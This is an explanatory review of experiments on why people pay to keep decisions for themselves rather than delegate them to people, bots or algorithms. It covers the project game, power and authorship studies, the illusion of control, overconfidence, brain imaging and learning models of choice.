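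Seeing the cost may also have made people less willing to bet on themselves. The group that never saw any estimates bet on themselves 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for the group that saw them. Owens and colleagues suspect that people are reluctant to make a choice that so plainly loses money. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the groups also differed in whether they saw the questions as they bet. If the effect is real, part of the premium depends on people not seeing the estimates.

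The experiment by Bartling and colleagues cannot show whether people know they are giving up money to keep a decision. Each principal set her minimum for handing over the decision in one part and priced the gambles in another, and she was never shown that her answers together implied a sacrifice. If she had been, she might have defended it or lowered her minimum.

### How large the premium is

Bartling and colleagues controlled best for beliefs about the other person, and the algorithm experiment had no other person to form beliefs about. The quiz allowed for overconfidence question by question. The three experiments that give a size compare as follows:

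| | Project game | Quiz bets | Shapes and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | The principal sets the agent's minimum effort | Participants estimate the partner's chances | The screen shows the success rate |
| Overconfidence | Effort fixes the chance of success | Participants estimate their own chances | Participants estimate their accuracy once, at the end |
| Attitude to risk | The same person prices both gambles | Both bets pay $20 or nothing | A separate gambling task allows a statistical correction |
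| Motives that remain | Regret, pleasure in deciding | Self-reliance, pride in one's answers | Dislike of fees or algorithms, pleasure in picking |
| Size | 16.7% | 8 to 15% | £2.50 for gains, £3.53 for losses |

Averaging these sizes would be wrong because they are measured in different ways. The 16.7 percent is how much more the gamble from handing over the decision must be worth than the gamble from keeping it. The 8 to 15 percent is a share of expected winnings. The £2.50 is 25 percent of the £10 prize, but about 44 percent of what participants expected to win from their own picks. There is no natural way to express the premium for losses as a percentage, because participants expected to lose money whatever they did.

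The share of decisions that people keep is also hard to compare across experiments, because it depends on how many good offers the experimenters included. For example, the same 50 participants would have used the algorithms more often if every algorithm had been free and nearly perfect.

Participants also gave up little money. In the algorithm experiment, their pay depended on the average result of ten randomly chosen trials. They earned about 70 pence less than they could have by delegating whenever that offered more money, although the estimated premiums were several times larger. The premium measures how much better an offer must be before someone accepts it, and most of the offers that participants turned down fell below that threshold.

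If the woman with the pension valued control at 16.7 percent of the $400,000 she expects from her own fund, she would turn down the adviser's $440,000 and keep the decision until the adviser's fund was worth about $467,000. She would also keep it at 15 percent, but at 8 percent she would hire the adviser. All three calculations assume that the premium keeps growing in proportion to the stakes. The evidence for that comes from games with doubled payoffs, in an experiment where people earned about €25 in the Cologne repeat.

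## Experiments that separate the motives for keeping a decision

The project game by Bartling, Fehr and Herz measured how much people would pay to keep a decision, but they could have several motives for keeping it. If the woman with the pension gives up $40,000 to pick her own fund, she may dislike having another person determine how much she retires on. Economists call this a desire for independence, or an aversion to interference. She may instead want self-reliance, which means carrying out her own decision, no matter who or what would otherwise make it. People also keep decisions because they like having power over others, such as the power a manager has when she decides her staff's bonuses. This motive hardly applies to a pension. To separate these motives, researchers vary who or what decides if the participant does not, and whom the decision affects.

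### Replacing the other person with a bot

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran the project game with students in France and Japan. Some principals had a human agent, and others had a computer program, or bot, with no person behind it. A third group had a bot that decided on behalf of a person, who did nothing except receive the agent's pay.

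A principal who faces only a bot cannot be avoiding a person's interference or enjoying power over anyone, so Ferreira and colleagues count her whole premium as self-reliance. Adding the passive person brings in power, because the principal's decision now affects that person's pay. Letting that person decide brings in interference as well. The other two motives are therefore differences between groups:

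power = premium with a bot acting for a person − premium with a bot alone

independence = premium with a human agent − premium with a bot acting for a person

The results from 274 principals, in points worth 2.5 euro cents each, were:

| | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Premium with a human agent | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| Premium with a bot acting for a person | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| Premium with a bot alone (self-reliance) | 36.5 | 40.9 |
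| Power | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence | −1.1 | −12.1 |

Ferreira and colleagues expected all three motives to matter, but only the value people placed on self-reliance was clearly above zero. In Japan, principals gave up about twice as much to avoid leaving a decision to a bot as to avoid leaving it to a person.

The estimates for power and independence are imprecise because each group had only 41 to 58 principals. Judging by the standard errors, the value of power in France could be from about −6 to 18 points, and 18 points would be nearly half the premium. The low Japanese premium with human agents may partly reflect trust. When asked afterwards, 51 percent of these principals thought the other player cared about their earnings, compared with 35 percent in France, and the Japanese principals who thought so demanded less effort before handing over the decision. But trust in a human agent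 can't explain why the premium also differed between the two kinds of bot.

The estimate for self-reliance has a different weakness. It is the entire premium with a bot, so it includes any error that the method introduces equally in all three groups. That error cancels out of the estimates for power and independence, which are each calculated by subtracting one premium from another. Principals could have caused such an error by carelessly copying their own planned effort as the minimum, but the two matched in only about a fifth of cases.

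### Paying to keep other people out

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, used a card game with 244 students in Cologne and reached a different conclusion. One player in each pair bid for the right to choose between two cards. Suppose one card was worth 75 points to her and the other 25. If she won the right, she would see which was which and take the 75. If she lost, the other player would take the card that was better for him, which gave her an even chance of 75 or 25. Someone who cared only about average points would bid 25 for the right.

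A cautious person would bid more, so Neri and Rommeswinkel also had everyone choose between sure sums and 50-50 gambles with similar payoffs. They used these answers to work out what each person should have bid. Actual bids were higher by about 20 percent of the difference between the two payoffs, or about 10 points in this example.

In another version, the winner made no choice and automatically received the higher payoff. She had no influence on the other player's pay, so all she gained beyond the money was protection from his decision. Students overbid by about as much as when winning let them choose. They also bid no more when their choice would affect the other player's pay. Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people value decision rights because they dislike interference, and report that this motive best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77 percent of participants.

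The lower figure comes from the versions with a choice, where a liking for choosing and a dislike of interference would lead to the same bids. Only the 77 percent figure is about interference alone, and it is based on 22 bidders.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a desire to carry out one's own decision crowds out the desire for independence, while the mere freedom to choose does not. But the way the motives were measured may also explain the disagreement. In both experiments, the motive that appeared largest was the one measured by comparing a game with a separate set of gambles, while those measured by comparing versions of the same game appeared small or uncertain. Neri and Rommeswinkel acknowledge that their estimate for interference could include the effects of any other difference between the game and the gambles. They also didn't test a version with a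 machine, so their students might have paid just as much to keep a bot from deciding.

Meemann varied whether chance or another person would make the choice if participants gave it up. She found that their main motive for keeping it was self-determination, which is close to what Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance. A dislike of interference mattered only when the gambles involved losses. She found no significant effect of a dislike of paternalism, meaning others deciding for one's own good.

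Some people will pay to keep their own answer instead of accepting an identical one from someone else. In *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, Lübbecke and Schnedler (2020) gave participants a logic puzzle and then had another person offer them a solution. About 20 percent of those who had solved the puzzle rejected an identical solution in favor of their own. They were willing to pay €2.10 on average to do so, about a quarter of what they earned for solving it.

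People refused partly to send the helper a message. About 25 percent refused when the helper would find out, whether or not the helper also learned that their solution was correct. When the helper would not find out, about 14 percent still refused, more than made equally costly mistakes. These people seem to have cared about authorship itself, since refusing could neither change the answer nor impress anyone.

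### Power over someone else's pay

In the project game and the card game, a participant who wanted power also got control over her own pay. In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2017) removed that overlap. Their participants could accept $12.30 each for themselves and a partner, or take a slightly different sum and set the partner's pay at anything from nothing to $16.30. Depending on the price, taking this power meant giving up as much as $2 or gaining as much as 25 cents.

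A participant might give up money to set her partner's pay because she wants her partner to be richer or poorer, so a second part of the experiment offered the same outcomes without that power. Suppose she gives up $1 and sets her partner's pay at $9. She later chooses between $11.30 for herself with $9 for her partner, and $12.30 for each of them. If she now takes the $12.30, she gave up the $1 to decide her partner's pay rather than to get that particular outcome.

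About 28 percent of participants behaved this way and showed no other concern for their partner's pay. They were willing to give up more than 10 percent of their own potential earnings. About 8 percent combined a taste for power with a concern for what their partner received, and 47 percent simply took the most money. People who cared about the outcome nearly always gave their partner the maximum, while those who only wanted power gave amounts across almost the whole range.

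The taste for power almost disappeared when the recipient was a charity, or when paying meant that a computer would pick the partner's amount at random. This may explain why the earlier experiments found so little of it. In the project game, the principal's decision only changes another person's chances. In the card game, she never learns which card the other player prefers, so she cannot knowingly help or hurt him.

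Pikulina and Tergiman also capped the partner's pay at $12.30, and participants then paid less for power. *Allure of Power* (2025), a later paper on the same game, points out that the cap both narrowed the range of options and removed the chance to be generous. Either change may explain the drop.

### People who pay to choose and people who pay not to

The average premium people place on keeping a decision can be positive even when some of them would rather not decide. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) measured what they call a preference for choice autonomy, the desire to make a decision oneself rather than have someone else make it, whatever the benefit of the decision. The term covers both self-reliance and a dislike of interference.

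The researchers recruited 1,422 people online. Each person first made ten choices between pairs of gambles, and the computer adjusted one gamble after every answer to find two that the person liked equally. It then offered those two gambles and measured how much the person would pay to choose between them, or to have someone else choose. Because the person liked both gambles equally, choosing had almost no instrumental value.

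| | Share of people | Average payment, as a share of the gamble's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Indifferent | 19.1% | 0% |
| Paid not to choose | 27.1% | 9% |

The overall average was 5.0 percent in favour of choosing. If the computer had misjudged which gambles people liked equally, some would have had reason to choose for themselves just to get the one they preferred. But the average was 5.6 percent among the half of participants whose answers were most consistent, and for them that benefit was worth less than 1 percent. The evidence for the two outer groups is weaker than the evidence for the average, because careless answers could put people in either group.

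It is hard to predict who will pay. Freundt and colleagues found no link between people's payments and their questionnaire scores for locus of control, confidence in their own abilities or desire for control. Neri and Rommeswinkel found little relation between overbidding and locus of control. In an earlier version of the study, *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy* (2023), age and income also made little difference, but people who paid to choose tended to take more risks.

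Nationality may matter more. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz used general population samples from nine countries and found that the preference was widespread but differed starkly between countries. Within countries, it was stronger among people who valued self-reliance and personal identity, but the differences between countries did not follow measures of individualism. This fits the results of Ferreira and colleagues, who had expected the French to value self-reliance more than the Japanese but found no significant difference.

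### Decisions shared by two people

If self-reliance drives the premium, the premium should be smaller when two people must agree on a decision, because neither is simply carrying out their own. In the Cologne repeat of the project game, pairs who worked well together had a premium about half that of individuals, but it was more than twice as large in pairs where someone felt excluded or gave up.

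The pairs who worked well together kept some of the premium. Buffat and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero in four of the ten games, but with only 21 pairs they could easily have missed a small premium in any single game. These pairs also communicated better. Their members' first proposals for the agent's minimum effort matched 89 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent in the other pairs. About 10 percent of their members confirmed a proposal before chatting with their partner, compared with a third in the other pairs.

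Discussion may have halved the premium by helping pairs catch careless mistakes, or the pairs who got on well may have included more careful people to begin with. The 60 individuals were not sorted in this way, and the more careful among them might also have had a premium that small. Only nine pairs were unhappy, too few to show that conflict makes people hold on to decisions.

### Ambiguity, regret, blame and a change of setting

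People often dislike risks whose odds they do not know (ambiguity), and they do not know the odds of what another person will do. If this dislike explained the premium, the premium should shrink when people know exactly how the other decider works. Ferreira and colleagues told principals that the bot would always pick the agent's favourite project and that every effort level from 0 to 100 was equally likely. In France the premium with this bot was not significantly lower than with a person, and in Japan it was much higher.

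Principals may instead have disliked the bot's randomness. To test this, Ferreira and colleagues ran further sessions with 172 principals, some of whom faced a bot that chose a single announced effort 95 percent of the time. The premium was no smaller in France and not significantly smaller in Japan. Ambiguity is an unlikely explanation in the card game too. Players with the right to decide chose their higher-paying card more than 98 percent of the time, so bidders had little reason to be unsure what the other player would do.

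Anticipated regret is harder to rule out. Neri and Rommeswinkel argue that losing 50 points should cause the same regret whether another player or pure chance is responsible, so their gamble questions account for it. This holds only if regret depends on the outcome alone. The woman with the pension might accept a bad year on the stock market but blame herself for letting someone else pick the fund. A direct test would vary whether people later learn what they missed, but neither team did this.

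Blame from others probably mattered little in these games, because participants had no boss or family to answer to. Outside the laboratory, a manager may keep a decision because she would be blamed for delegating it badly, or delegate it so that someone else takes the blame.

The most serious remaining problem is the change of setting between the two parts of the project game. Participants who are more cautious when pricing gambles than when deciding whether to delegate will seem to value control even if they don't. Ferreira and colleagues simulated people who ignored risk in the first part and avoided it in the second. Their risk aversion had to be at least 2 to produce premiums as large as the real ones, on a scale where most people in a well-known earlier experiment fell between −0.15 and 0.68. A second simulation, in which people misjudged probabilities when pricing gambles, produced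 a premium of 9.5 points in France, roughly a quarter of the real one, and 6 in Japan, also well short of the real figure.

Freundt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people directly what they would pay to choose. The average premium was 5 percent, and 54 percent of people had a positive premium. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, the averages ranged from 13 to 25 percent, and 89 percent of principals had a positive premium. The percentages have different bases and the tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure the error in the project game. But if the two-part method inflated the premium, one would expect a gap like this.

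### What changes when the other decider is a machine

Each motive leads to a different prediction about what happens to the premium when a machine replaces the other person:

| Motive | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Stays the same |
| Independence from other people | Falls, unless people stand behind the machine |
| Power over others | Falls, unless the decision still affects someone |
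| Sending a message to the other decider | Disappears if nobody sees the refusal |
| Dislike of ambiguity | Falls if people know how the machine decides, and rises if they do not |
| Regret at having handed over the decision | Stays about the same |
| Wanting someone else to take the blame | Rises if people feel they cannot blame a machine |

The French results fit self-reliance best. Freundt and colleagues got an intermediate result when they replaced the other person with a coin toss. The average payment for choosing fell by half but stayed above zero, and 46.7 percent of people still paid to choose. About half the premium there seems to have depended on keeping another person from deciding. The Japanese premium rose when a bot replaced the human agent, which neither self-reliance nor independence predicts. Trust in human agents or a wish to have someone to blame could each explain part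 of the rise, though Ferreira and colleagues did not test for the wish to blame.

The bot and the coin used no judgement, so these experiments can't show how people would treat a machine that decides better than they do. They also don't show whether people would see a capable AI as a machine. If a fund company ran the AI that offered to manage the woman's pension, she might see it as the company's agent and want to keep it out of her decisions for the same reasons she would keep out a human adviser.

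## Whether people keep decisions because they overrate themselves

People in these experiments gave up money to keep decisions, but they may not have realized it. They may have kept control because they overestimated how well they would do, in which case the preference would vanish if their beliefs were accurate. This is a debunking argument, which discredits an attitude by tracing it to a mistake. It would apply to the woman with the pension if she expected $460,000 from her own picks, because she would hire the adviser once she learned that the true figure was $400,000.

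People can overrate themselves in tasks where skill may matter, such as picking funds, and in those where it doesn't, such as playing a lottery. Much of the research uses lotteries because anyone who believes they can influence a random draw is certainly wrong.

### Langer's lottery tickets

The term "illusion of control" comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), she proposed that people become too confident in games of chance that resemble games of skill. She tested four features of skilled activities that might have this effect: choice, competition, familiarity and involvement.

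Clark and Wohl (2021) describe Langer's best-known study in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven workers picked their own card, and the experimenter gave 26 others a card matching one that someone in the first group had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had picked their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

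Another of Langer's studies varied involvement instead of choice. Some participants learned the three numbers on their ticket one at a time over several days, and others learned them all at once. Everyone could then swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who learned their numbers one at a time, 64 percent kept their original ticket, compared with 32 percent of the others.

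These results seemed to show that people value choice because it makes them feel more likely to win. Psychologists have cited Langer's paper more than 7,000 times, and it influenced how therapists treat problem gambling. Elliot Aronson's textbook *The Social Animal* uses the illusion of control to explain why most state lotteries let people pick their own numbers.

The prices in the football-card study do not directly measure what people believed about their chances. If beliefs explained the whole difference, and people priced tickets in proportion to their chance of winning, those who picked their card must have thought it more than four times as likely to win as the others thought theirs was. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) offers two other explanations, neither of which requires people to misjudge the odds. Those who picked a card may have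 liked it more because they chose a favourite player, while the others received a card that someone else had liked. People may also have expected more regret if they sold a ticket they had picked and it then won.

Kühberger, Perner and colleagues also tried to reproduce the result four times and failed each time, as the statistician Andrew Gelman recounts in *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). They wrote in 1995 that they had found no replications of the football-card study in social psychology or decision theory, and they suspected that unpublished failures far outnumbered the few positive reports.

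### Seventeen experiments on choice and luck

Klusowski and colleagues expected the effect to be robust when they began. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and preregistered their methods and main analyses. Seven of the experiments used lotteries in which some people chose their numbers and others received random ones. In some of these, participants rated their chances, and in others they decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to bet. Other experiments used a roulette wheel, or chocolates that looked identical but supposedly had different flavours.

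In the first nine experiments, choosing made no significant difference. To check that their measures could detect a difference at all, the researchers then ran a lottery in two versions. Every number had a 35 percent chance of winning in one version, while the chances ranged from 10 to 60 percent in the other. Only in the second version did people who chose their number bet more. Some of the results were:

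| Task | Measure | Chose | Did not choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers out of six | Felt chance of winning (1 to 9) | 5.49 | 5.45 |
| One number out of six | Average bet | 21 cents | 21 cents |
| One number, odds unknown | Average bet | 27 cents | 26 cents |
| One of four chocolates | Satisfaction after eating it (1 to 9) | 7.11 | 7.00 |
| One number, all with equal odds | Average bet | 18 cents | 18 cents |
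| One number, odds from 10 to 60 percent | Average bet | 25 cents | 20 cents |

The chocolate experiment also included 152 people who could either choose a chocolate or have one picked at random. Only 31 percent wanted to choose, whereas about 83 percent of the students in Israel wanted to keep opening closed boxes themselves. The students were playing for points and had already made 50 picks, so they may have enjoyed choosing more.

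Klusowski and colleagues did find a difference when they hid a $1 prize in one of several identical boxes and asked people for the exact probability that their box would win. With three boxes, the average answer was 35.6 percent among people who had chosen their box and 32.1 percent among people who had received one at random. Three similar experiments found gaps of about two percentage points. Even so, between 76 and 85 percent of participants in the four experiments gave the correct probability.

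### How a gap can appear when nobody changes their mind

Klusowski and colleagues suspected that choosing had not caused the gap. Some people may already have believed that one box was luckier than the others, and choosing let them take it.

Suppose 120 people see three identical boxes. Ninety of them believe that each box has a 33.3 percent chance. The other 30 each have a favourite, which they give a 50 percent chance, and they give the remaining boxes 25 percent each. If everyone chooses, all 30 take their favourite. If a computer assigns the boxes, only about 10 of the 30 get their favourite, and the other 20 get a box they rate at 25 percent. The average rating people give their own box is then:

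| | If they choose | If the computer assigns |
|---|---|---|
| 90 people without a favourite | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 30 people with a favourite | 50% | (10 × 50% + 20 × 25%) ÷ 30 = 33.3% |
| All 120 | 37.5% | 33.3% |

The people who choose seem more optimistic by about four points, although choosing has not altered anyone's beliefs.

To test which explanation was right, Klusowski and colleagues looked at the probability people gave to whichever box they rated highest. In the example, this averages 37.5 percent whether or not people choose. If choosing created an illusion, that probability should rise after they choose. In the last of the 17 experiments, the average was 38.0 percent among people who had not yet received a box, 37.3 percent among those who had chosen one and 40.6 percent among those who had received one at random. About a quarter of the people asked beforehand gave the boxes unequal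 chances, even though the instructions said the chances were equal.

Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated this experiment with 3,064 people. The share who gave the boxes unequal chances was 22.0 percent after choosing a box, 22.2 percent after being randomly assigned one and 20.7 percent beforehand. The belief that the chances were unequal was much more common among people who scored highly on a superstition questionnaire, with items such as "Your birthday affects your destiny." It was also more common among people with symptoms of problem gambling, but not among gamblers in general.

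These results concern a single choice with a small prize and don't rule out every illusion of control. In *The deployment of personal luck* (2002), Wohl and Enzle found that having a choice in a game of chance made people feel luckier and more likely to win. Early success may also mislead people. In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated a 1975 experiment by Langer and Jane Roth and found that people who won early when guessing coin tosses rated their ability to predict them more highly.

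Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but they doubt that this refutes Langer. People playing real lotteries often choose birthdays or avoid runs such as 1-2-3-4-5-6, so their choices also reflect beliefs they already had. Clark and Wohl see choice as one of many things that can strengthen a feeling that the game involves more than chance.

The debunking argument can hold even if choosing never creates a false belief. In the example, the 30 people with a favourite box expect a 50 percent chance if they choose and 33.3 percent if the computer assigns, so they would pay to choose because of a mistake. The argument depends on how many people hold such beliefs and whether everyone else would pay too.

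### Paying for a choice made in the dark

Sloof and von Siemens (2014), in *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, measured both in an experiment with 138 people in Amsterdam. Participants first spent five minutes adding three-digit numbers and five minutes counting letters, earning 10 cents for each correct answer. Nearly all preferred adding, averaging 31 correct answers compared with 13 for counting. A choice between "Task A" and "Task B" then determined which task they would repeat. No participant knew which label stood for which task, so the right to choose gave no advantage.

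Each participant bid up to 50 cents to have their own choice count instead of another participant's. They also estimated the chance that their own choice would get them the task they wanted, and the chance that the other person's would. Both chances were actually 50 percent.

About 53 percent of participants answered both questions correctly. If the debunking argument fully explained the bids, these people should have bid nothing, but they bid 15.1 cents on average. Since 56 percent of them did bid nothing, the rest must have bid about 35 cents on average.

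Another 26 percent of participants believed they would choose better than the other person. Their average bid was 26.4 cents, compared with 18.8 cents for all 138 participants.

Sloof and von Siemens estimate that the illusion might explain at least 44 percent of what people bid. They multiplied each person's imagined advantage by the extra money that person could expect from the better task, and the result averaged 8.3 cents. The estimate assumes that people bid the full value of their imagined advantage, which they probably did not. Since most participants imagined no advantage, those who did must have valued it at roughly 30 cents, yet they bid only about 11 cents more than people with accurate beliefs. The 50-cent limit may have kept some of them from bidding more.

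A simpler calculation gives a smaller share, about a fifth. If everyone had bid like the people with accurate beliefs, the average bid would have fallen from 18.8 to 15.1 cents. This assumes that people with the illusion would have bid like the rest without it. The experiment cannot establish that because it did not change anyone's beliefs.

The causation could also run the other way. Participants stated their beliefs through the kind of procedure that Benoît and colleagues warned about, so those who liked deciding for its own sake had a reason to exaggerate their chances. But Sloof and von Siemens had found the same link between beliefs and bids in earlier sessions with 114 people, who gained nothing by exaggerating.

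Some people who answered "50 percent" may still have had a hunch too vague to report as a probability, which could account for part of the 15 cents. Among those who preferred adding, 80 percent chose Task A for themselves, perhaps because adding had come first, but only 68 percent chose it for another participant. Some participants may also have assumed that anything for sale in an experiment must be worth something.

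These sums were small, and people may not be willing to pay much to act for themselves. Sloof and von Siemens cite an investment experiment by Charness and Gneezy in which 68 percent of participants preferred to roll the die themselves when it was free, but only 9 percent would pay 50 cents to do so.

### People who have more control than they think

The debunking argument also assumes that accurate beliefs would make people less attached to their decisions. This may be wrong for people with a lot of control. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, found in three studies that these people underestimate their control.

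Collins (2016), in the blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes a task in which people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. When clicking worked 0 or 15 percent of the time, they tended to overestimate their control. When it worked 85 percent of the time, they underestimated it, and when it always worked, they judged it accurately.

Gino and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how much control they have, but do not always overestimate it. Someone who has no control can only err by overestimating it. If half the people in a lottery correctly say that they have no control and the other half guess 10 percent, the average is 5 percent, and the group appears to have an illusion of control. Experiments that use only games of chance will therefore keep finding overestimates, even if people underestimate their control just as often in other situations.

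These data call for some caution because Francesca Gino handled all the data files for this paper, according to Don Moore's report on Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. Moore has since directly replicated the second study and largely reproduced the original result.

Someone who underestimates her control might hand over decisions that she would keep if she knew how much control she had. However, having control is different from using it well. The woman with the pension has complete control over which fund she picks, and she could know this and still overrate her ability to pick a good one.

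### Overconfidence where skill matters

Evidence that people overrate their skill is harder to explain away. Clark and Wohl cite findings that stock traders and people who favour poker or sports betting overestimate how good they are. Skill does affect the results of these games, so such people have some control but overestimate how much. Sloof and von Siemens cite a study in which investment bank traders who showed a stronger illusion of control in a computer task earned less and had lower performance ratings.

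Holding power may also make people overrate themselves. Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues report in *Illusory Control* that giving people the role of a manager rather than a subordinate led them to perceive control over things beyond their reach. Sloof and von Siemens suggest that people with a slight taste for control could seek positions of authority, come to overrate their influence there, and then defend their authority more fiercely. If so, managers might be more prone to overrating their influence than the participants in most laboratory games.

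Overconfidence explains part of the control premium, but probably not all of it. In the experiment with shapes and algorithms, it accounted for roughly a fifth (about 65 pence) of the £3.15 by which an algorithm had to beat people's own picks. The project game left little room for overconfidence and still produced an average gap of 16.7 percent. People might overrate themselves by much more when a decision seems to call for judgement, such as picking a pension fund, than when they are guessing about coloured shapes.

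Even a modest overestimate of her own skill could determine whether the woman keeps the decision. Suppose she would refuse any adviser whose fund was worth less than $500,000. She expects $460,000 from her own picks, so she is knowingly willing to give up $40,000 to decide for herself. Her picks would actually bring only $400,000, so the other $60,000 she would give up comes from overrating herself. If she learned this and still valued deciding as much, she would accept any fund worth more than $440,000. The adviser's fund is worth exactly $440,000, so she would no longer mind which of them decided.

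## Brain imaging and learning models of choice

Where overconfidence does not explain the control premium, the brain may treat the chance to choose as a reward, like food or money. Neuroscientists have looked for signs of this in brain scans and built models of how people could learn to find choice rewarding.

Most of this work concerns two brain regions, the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The striatum lies deep in the brain and receives a large supply of dopamine. Its lower part, the ventral striatum, becomes more active when people win money or see a signal that they might. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, tends to become more active the more a person values what is on offer. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* (2022), a review of research on eating, cites a meta-analysis of several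 types of reward, including food and money. In that analysis, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was the only region whose activity followed the value of each type separately.

Functional MRI measures neural activity indirectly. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, which has slightly different magnetic properties from oxygen-poor blood, and the scanner detects the change a few seconds later. Researchers look for brain areas where the signal differs between two conditions, such as trials with and without a choice.

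### Cues that announce a choice

In *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (2011), Leotti and Delgado scanned people's brains as they saw cues showing whether they would get to choose on the next trial. Trials with and without a choice paid the same. Participants liked the choice cues better, and their ventral striatum was more active while they waited to choose, before they had won anything.

But participants may not have believed the payoffs were equal. Medical Xpress (2011) reported that they tended to feel in control of the outcomes when they could choose. The striatum could therefore have been responding to money they hoped to win by choosing.

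In *The Value of Exercising Control Over Monetary Gains and Losses* (2014), Leotti and Delgado added losses. When a trial could bring a gain, the earlier result held. When it could bring a loss, participants on average liked both cues equally, and their striatal activity did not differ either. But in a second experiment, where only losses were possible, participants again preferred the choice cue, and the striatum again responded more to it. People may judge outcomes against the alternatives, so that avoiding a loss feels like a gain only when no actual gain is available. If so, the appeal of choosing depends on what people expect to get from it, which would weaken the case that they value choice regardless of its outcome.

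*The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning* (2019) used an adapted version of the task with 122 people. Choice cues again increased activity in the striatum, where the researchers had planned to look. They also increased activity in the cerebellum, insula and cingulate cortex. Many demanding tasks engage these three areas, so some of the response to a choice cue may come from preparing to decide.

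In *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics*, David Stolz and colleagues varied how much control people felt they had. In one game, participants guessed which of two colours would win. The other game seemed to depend on skill, because participants tried to find the brightest square among many shades of one colour. But the researchers fixed the chance of winning at 50 percent in both games. Among 39 people in the scanner, the ventral striatum responded more to the cue for the skill game than to the cue for the guessing game, although both involved a choice.

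The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active after wins than after failures, and after the skill game than after the guessing game. Some of the extra activity in the skill game was in areas that other studies link to thinking about oneself. Participants also felt prouder of wins they attributed to skill, and in a separate group, pride predicted who would give up money to play the skill game. These people may have been paying for the chance to earn a success, which is narrower than wanting control. The woman with the pension would feel little of this pride if she picked her fund by tossing a coin, although she would still have the right to choose it.

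### The value of control in the scanner

Wang and Delgado (2019), in *Corticostriatal Circuits Encode the Subjective Value of Perceived Control*, measured how much reward people would give up for control. Participants repeatedly chose whether to play a game for money with or without control. The researchers varied the expected value of the two options until they found pairs where participants were equally likely to pick either. The difference in expected value between the options in such a pair is the value of control.

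On average, control raised the value of an option by 30 percent, so a game worth $1 with control was about as attractive as one worth $1.30 without it. The ventral striatum responded whenever an option with control was available, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the extra 30 percent.

The scan supports the idea that control affected how people valued the options, not just how often they pressed one button. But a mistaken belief could produce the same result. Suppose a game pays $2 half the time, so it is worth $1. A participant who thinks that control raises her chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent will value it at $1.30, and her brain may register that value even if she does not care about control itself. Wang and Delgado call their measure the value of perceived control, and interpreting it would require knowing what each participant believed about the odds.

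### Learning more from good surprises

Learning models offer an explanation of how choosing could become attractive. They start from a simple rule for updating what a person expects from an option:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when the outcome is better than expected. The learning rate determines how much one outcome changes the expectation.

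*A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice* (Cockburn, Collins and Frank, 2014) proposed that positive prediction errors have a larger effect on learning after a free choice. *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia* (Niv, Langdon and Radulescu, 2015) describes the 2014 experiment. Participants learned the value of six options by choosing between pairs of them. On other trials, they saw pairs from a second set of six and had to take the option the computer marked. These forced trials exactly copied the participant's own earlier choices, so a simple learning model would value each freely chosen option and its forced counterpart equally.

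When participants later chose between the twins, they preferred the one they had chosen freely. This held for all three options that won more often than they lost, but not for those that mostly lost.

In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, Munuera and colleagues use a different rule, which adds a fixed bonus whenever a person chooses freely, treating the choice itself as a small reward. In the example below, a win pays $1 and a loss pays nothing. The learning rate is 0.2, and everyone initially expects 50 cents. One version multiplies positive prediction errors by 1.5 after a free choice, and the other adds a 10-cent bonus to every freely chosen outcome.

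| After each trial | Forced option | Free choice, larger positive errors | Free choice, 10-cent bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Win | $0.60 | $0.65 | $0.62 |
| Loss | $0.48 | $0.52 | $0.52 |
| Win | $0.58 | $0.66 | $0.63 |
| Loss | $0.47 | $0.53 | $0.53 |

With larger positive errors, the first win is 50 cents above the expectation, which rises by 0.2 × 1.5 × 50, or 15 cents. With the bonus, the win feels like $1.10, so the error is 60 cents and the expectation rises by 0.2 × 60, or 12 cents. If wins and losses remain equally common, the expectation settles around 50 cents for the forced option and around 60 cents for both free versions.

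The two rules differ in whether they imply that people value choosing for its own sake. Under the rule with larger positive errors, a person comes to expect more money from the chosen option than it pays. Her preference comes from learning the wrong value, so it is closer to overconfidence than to intrinsic value. If the woman with the pension learned this way, good years would raise her opinion of her own fund more than of the adviser's, and after ten years she might think hers the better of two identical funds. Under the bonus rule, she could know exactly what each fund had paid and still get something extra from having picked one.

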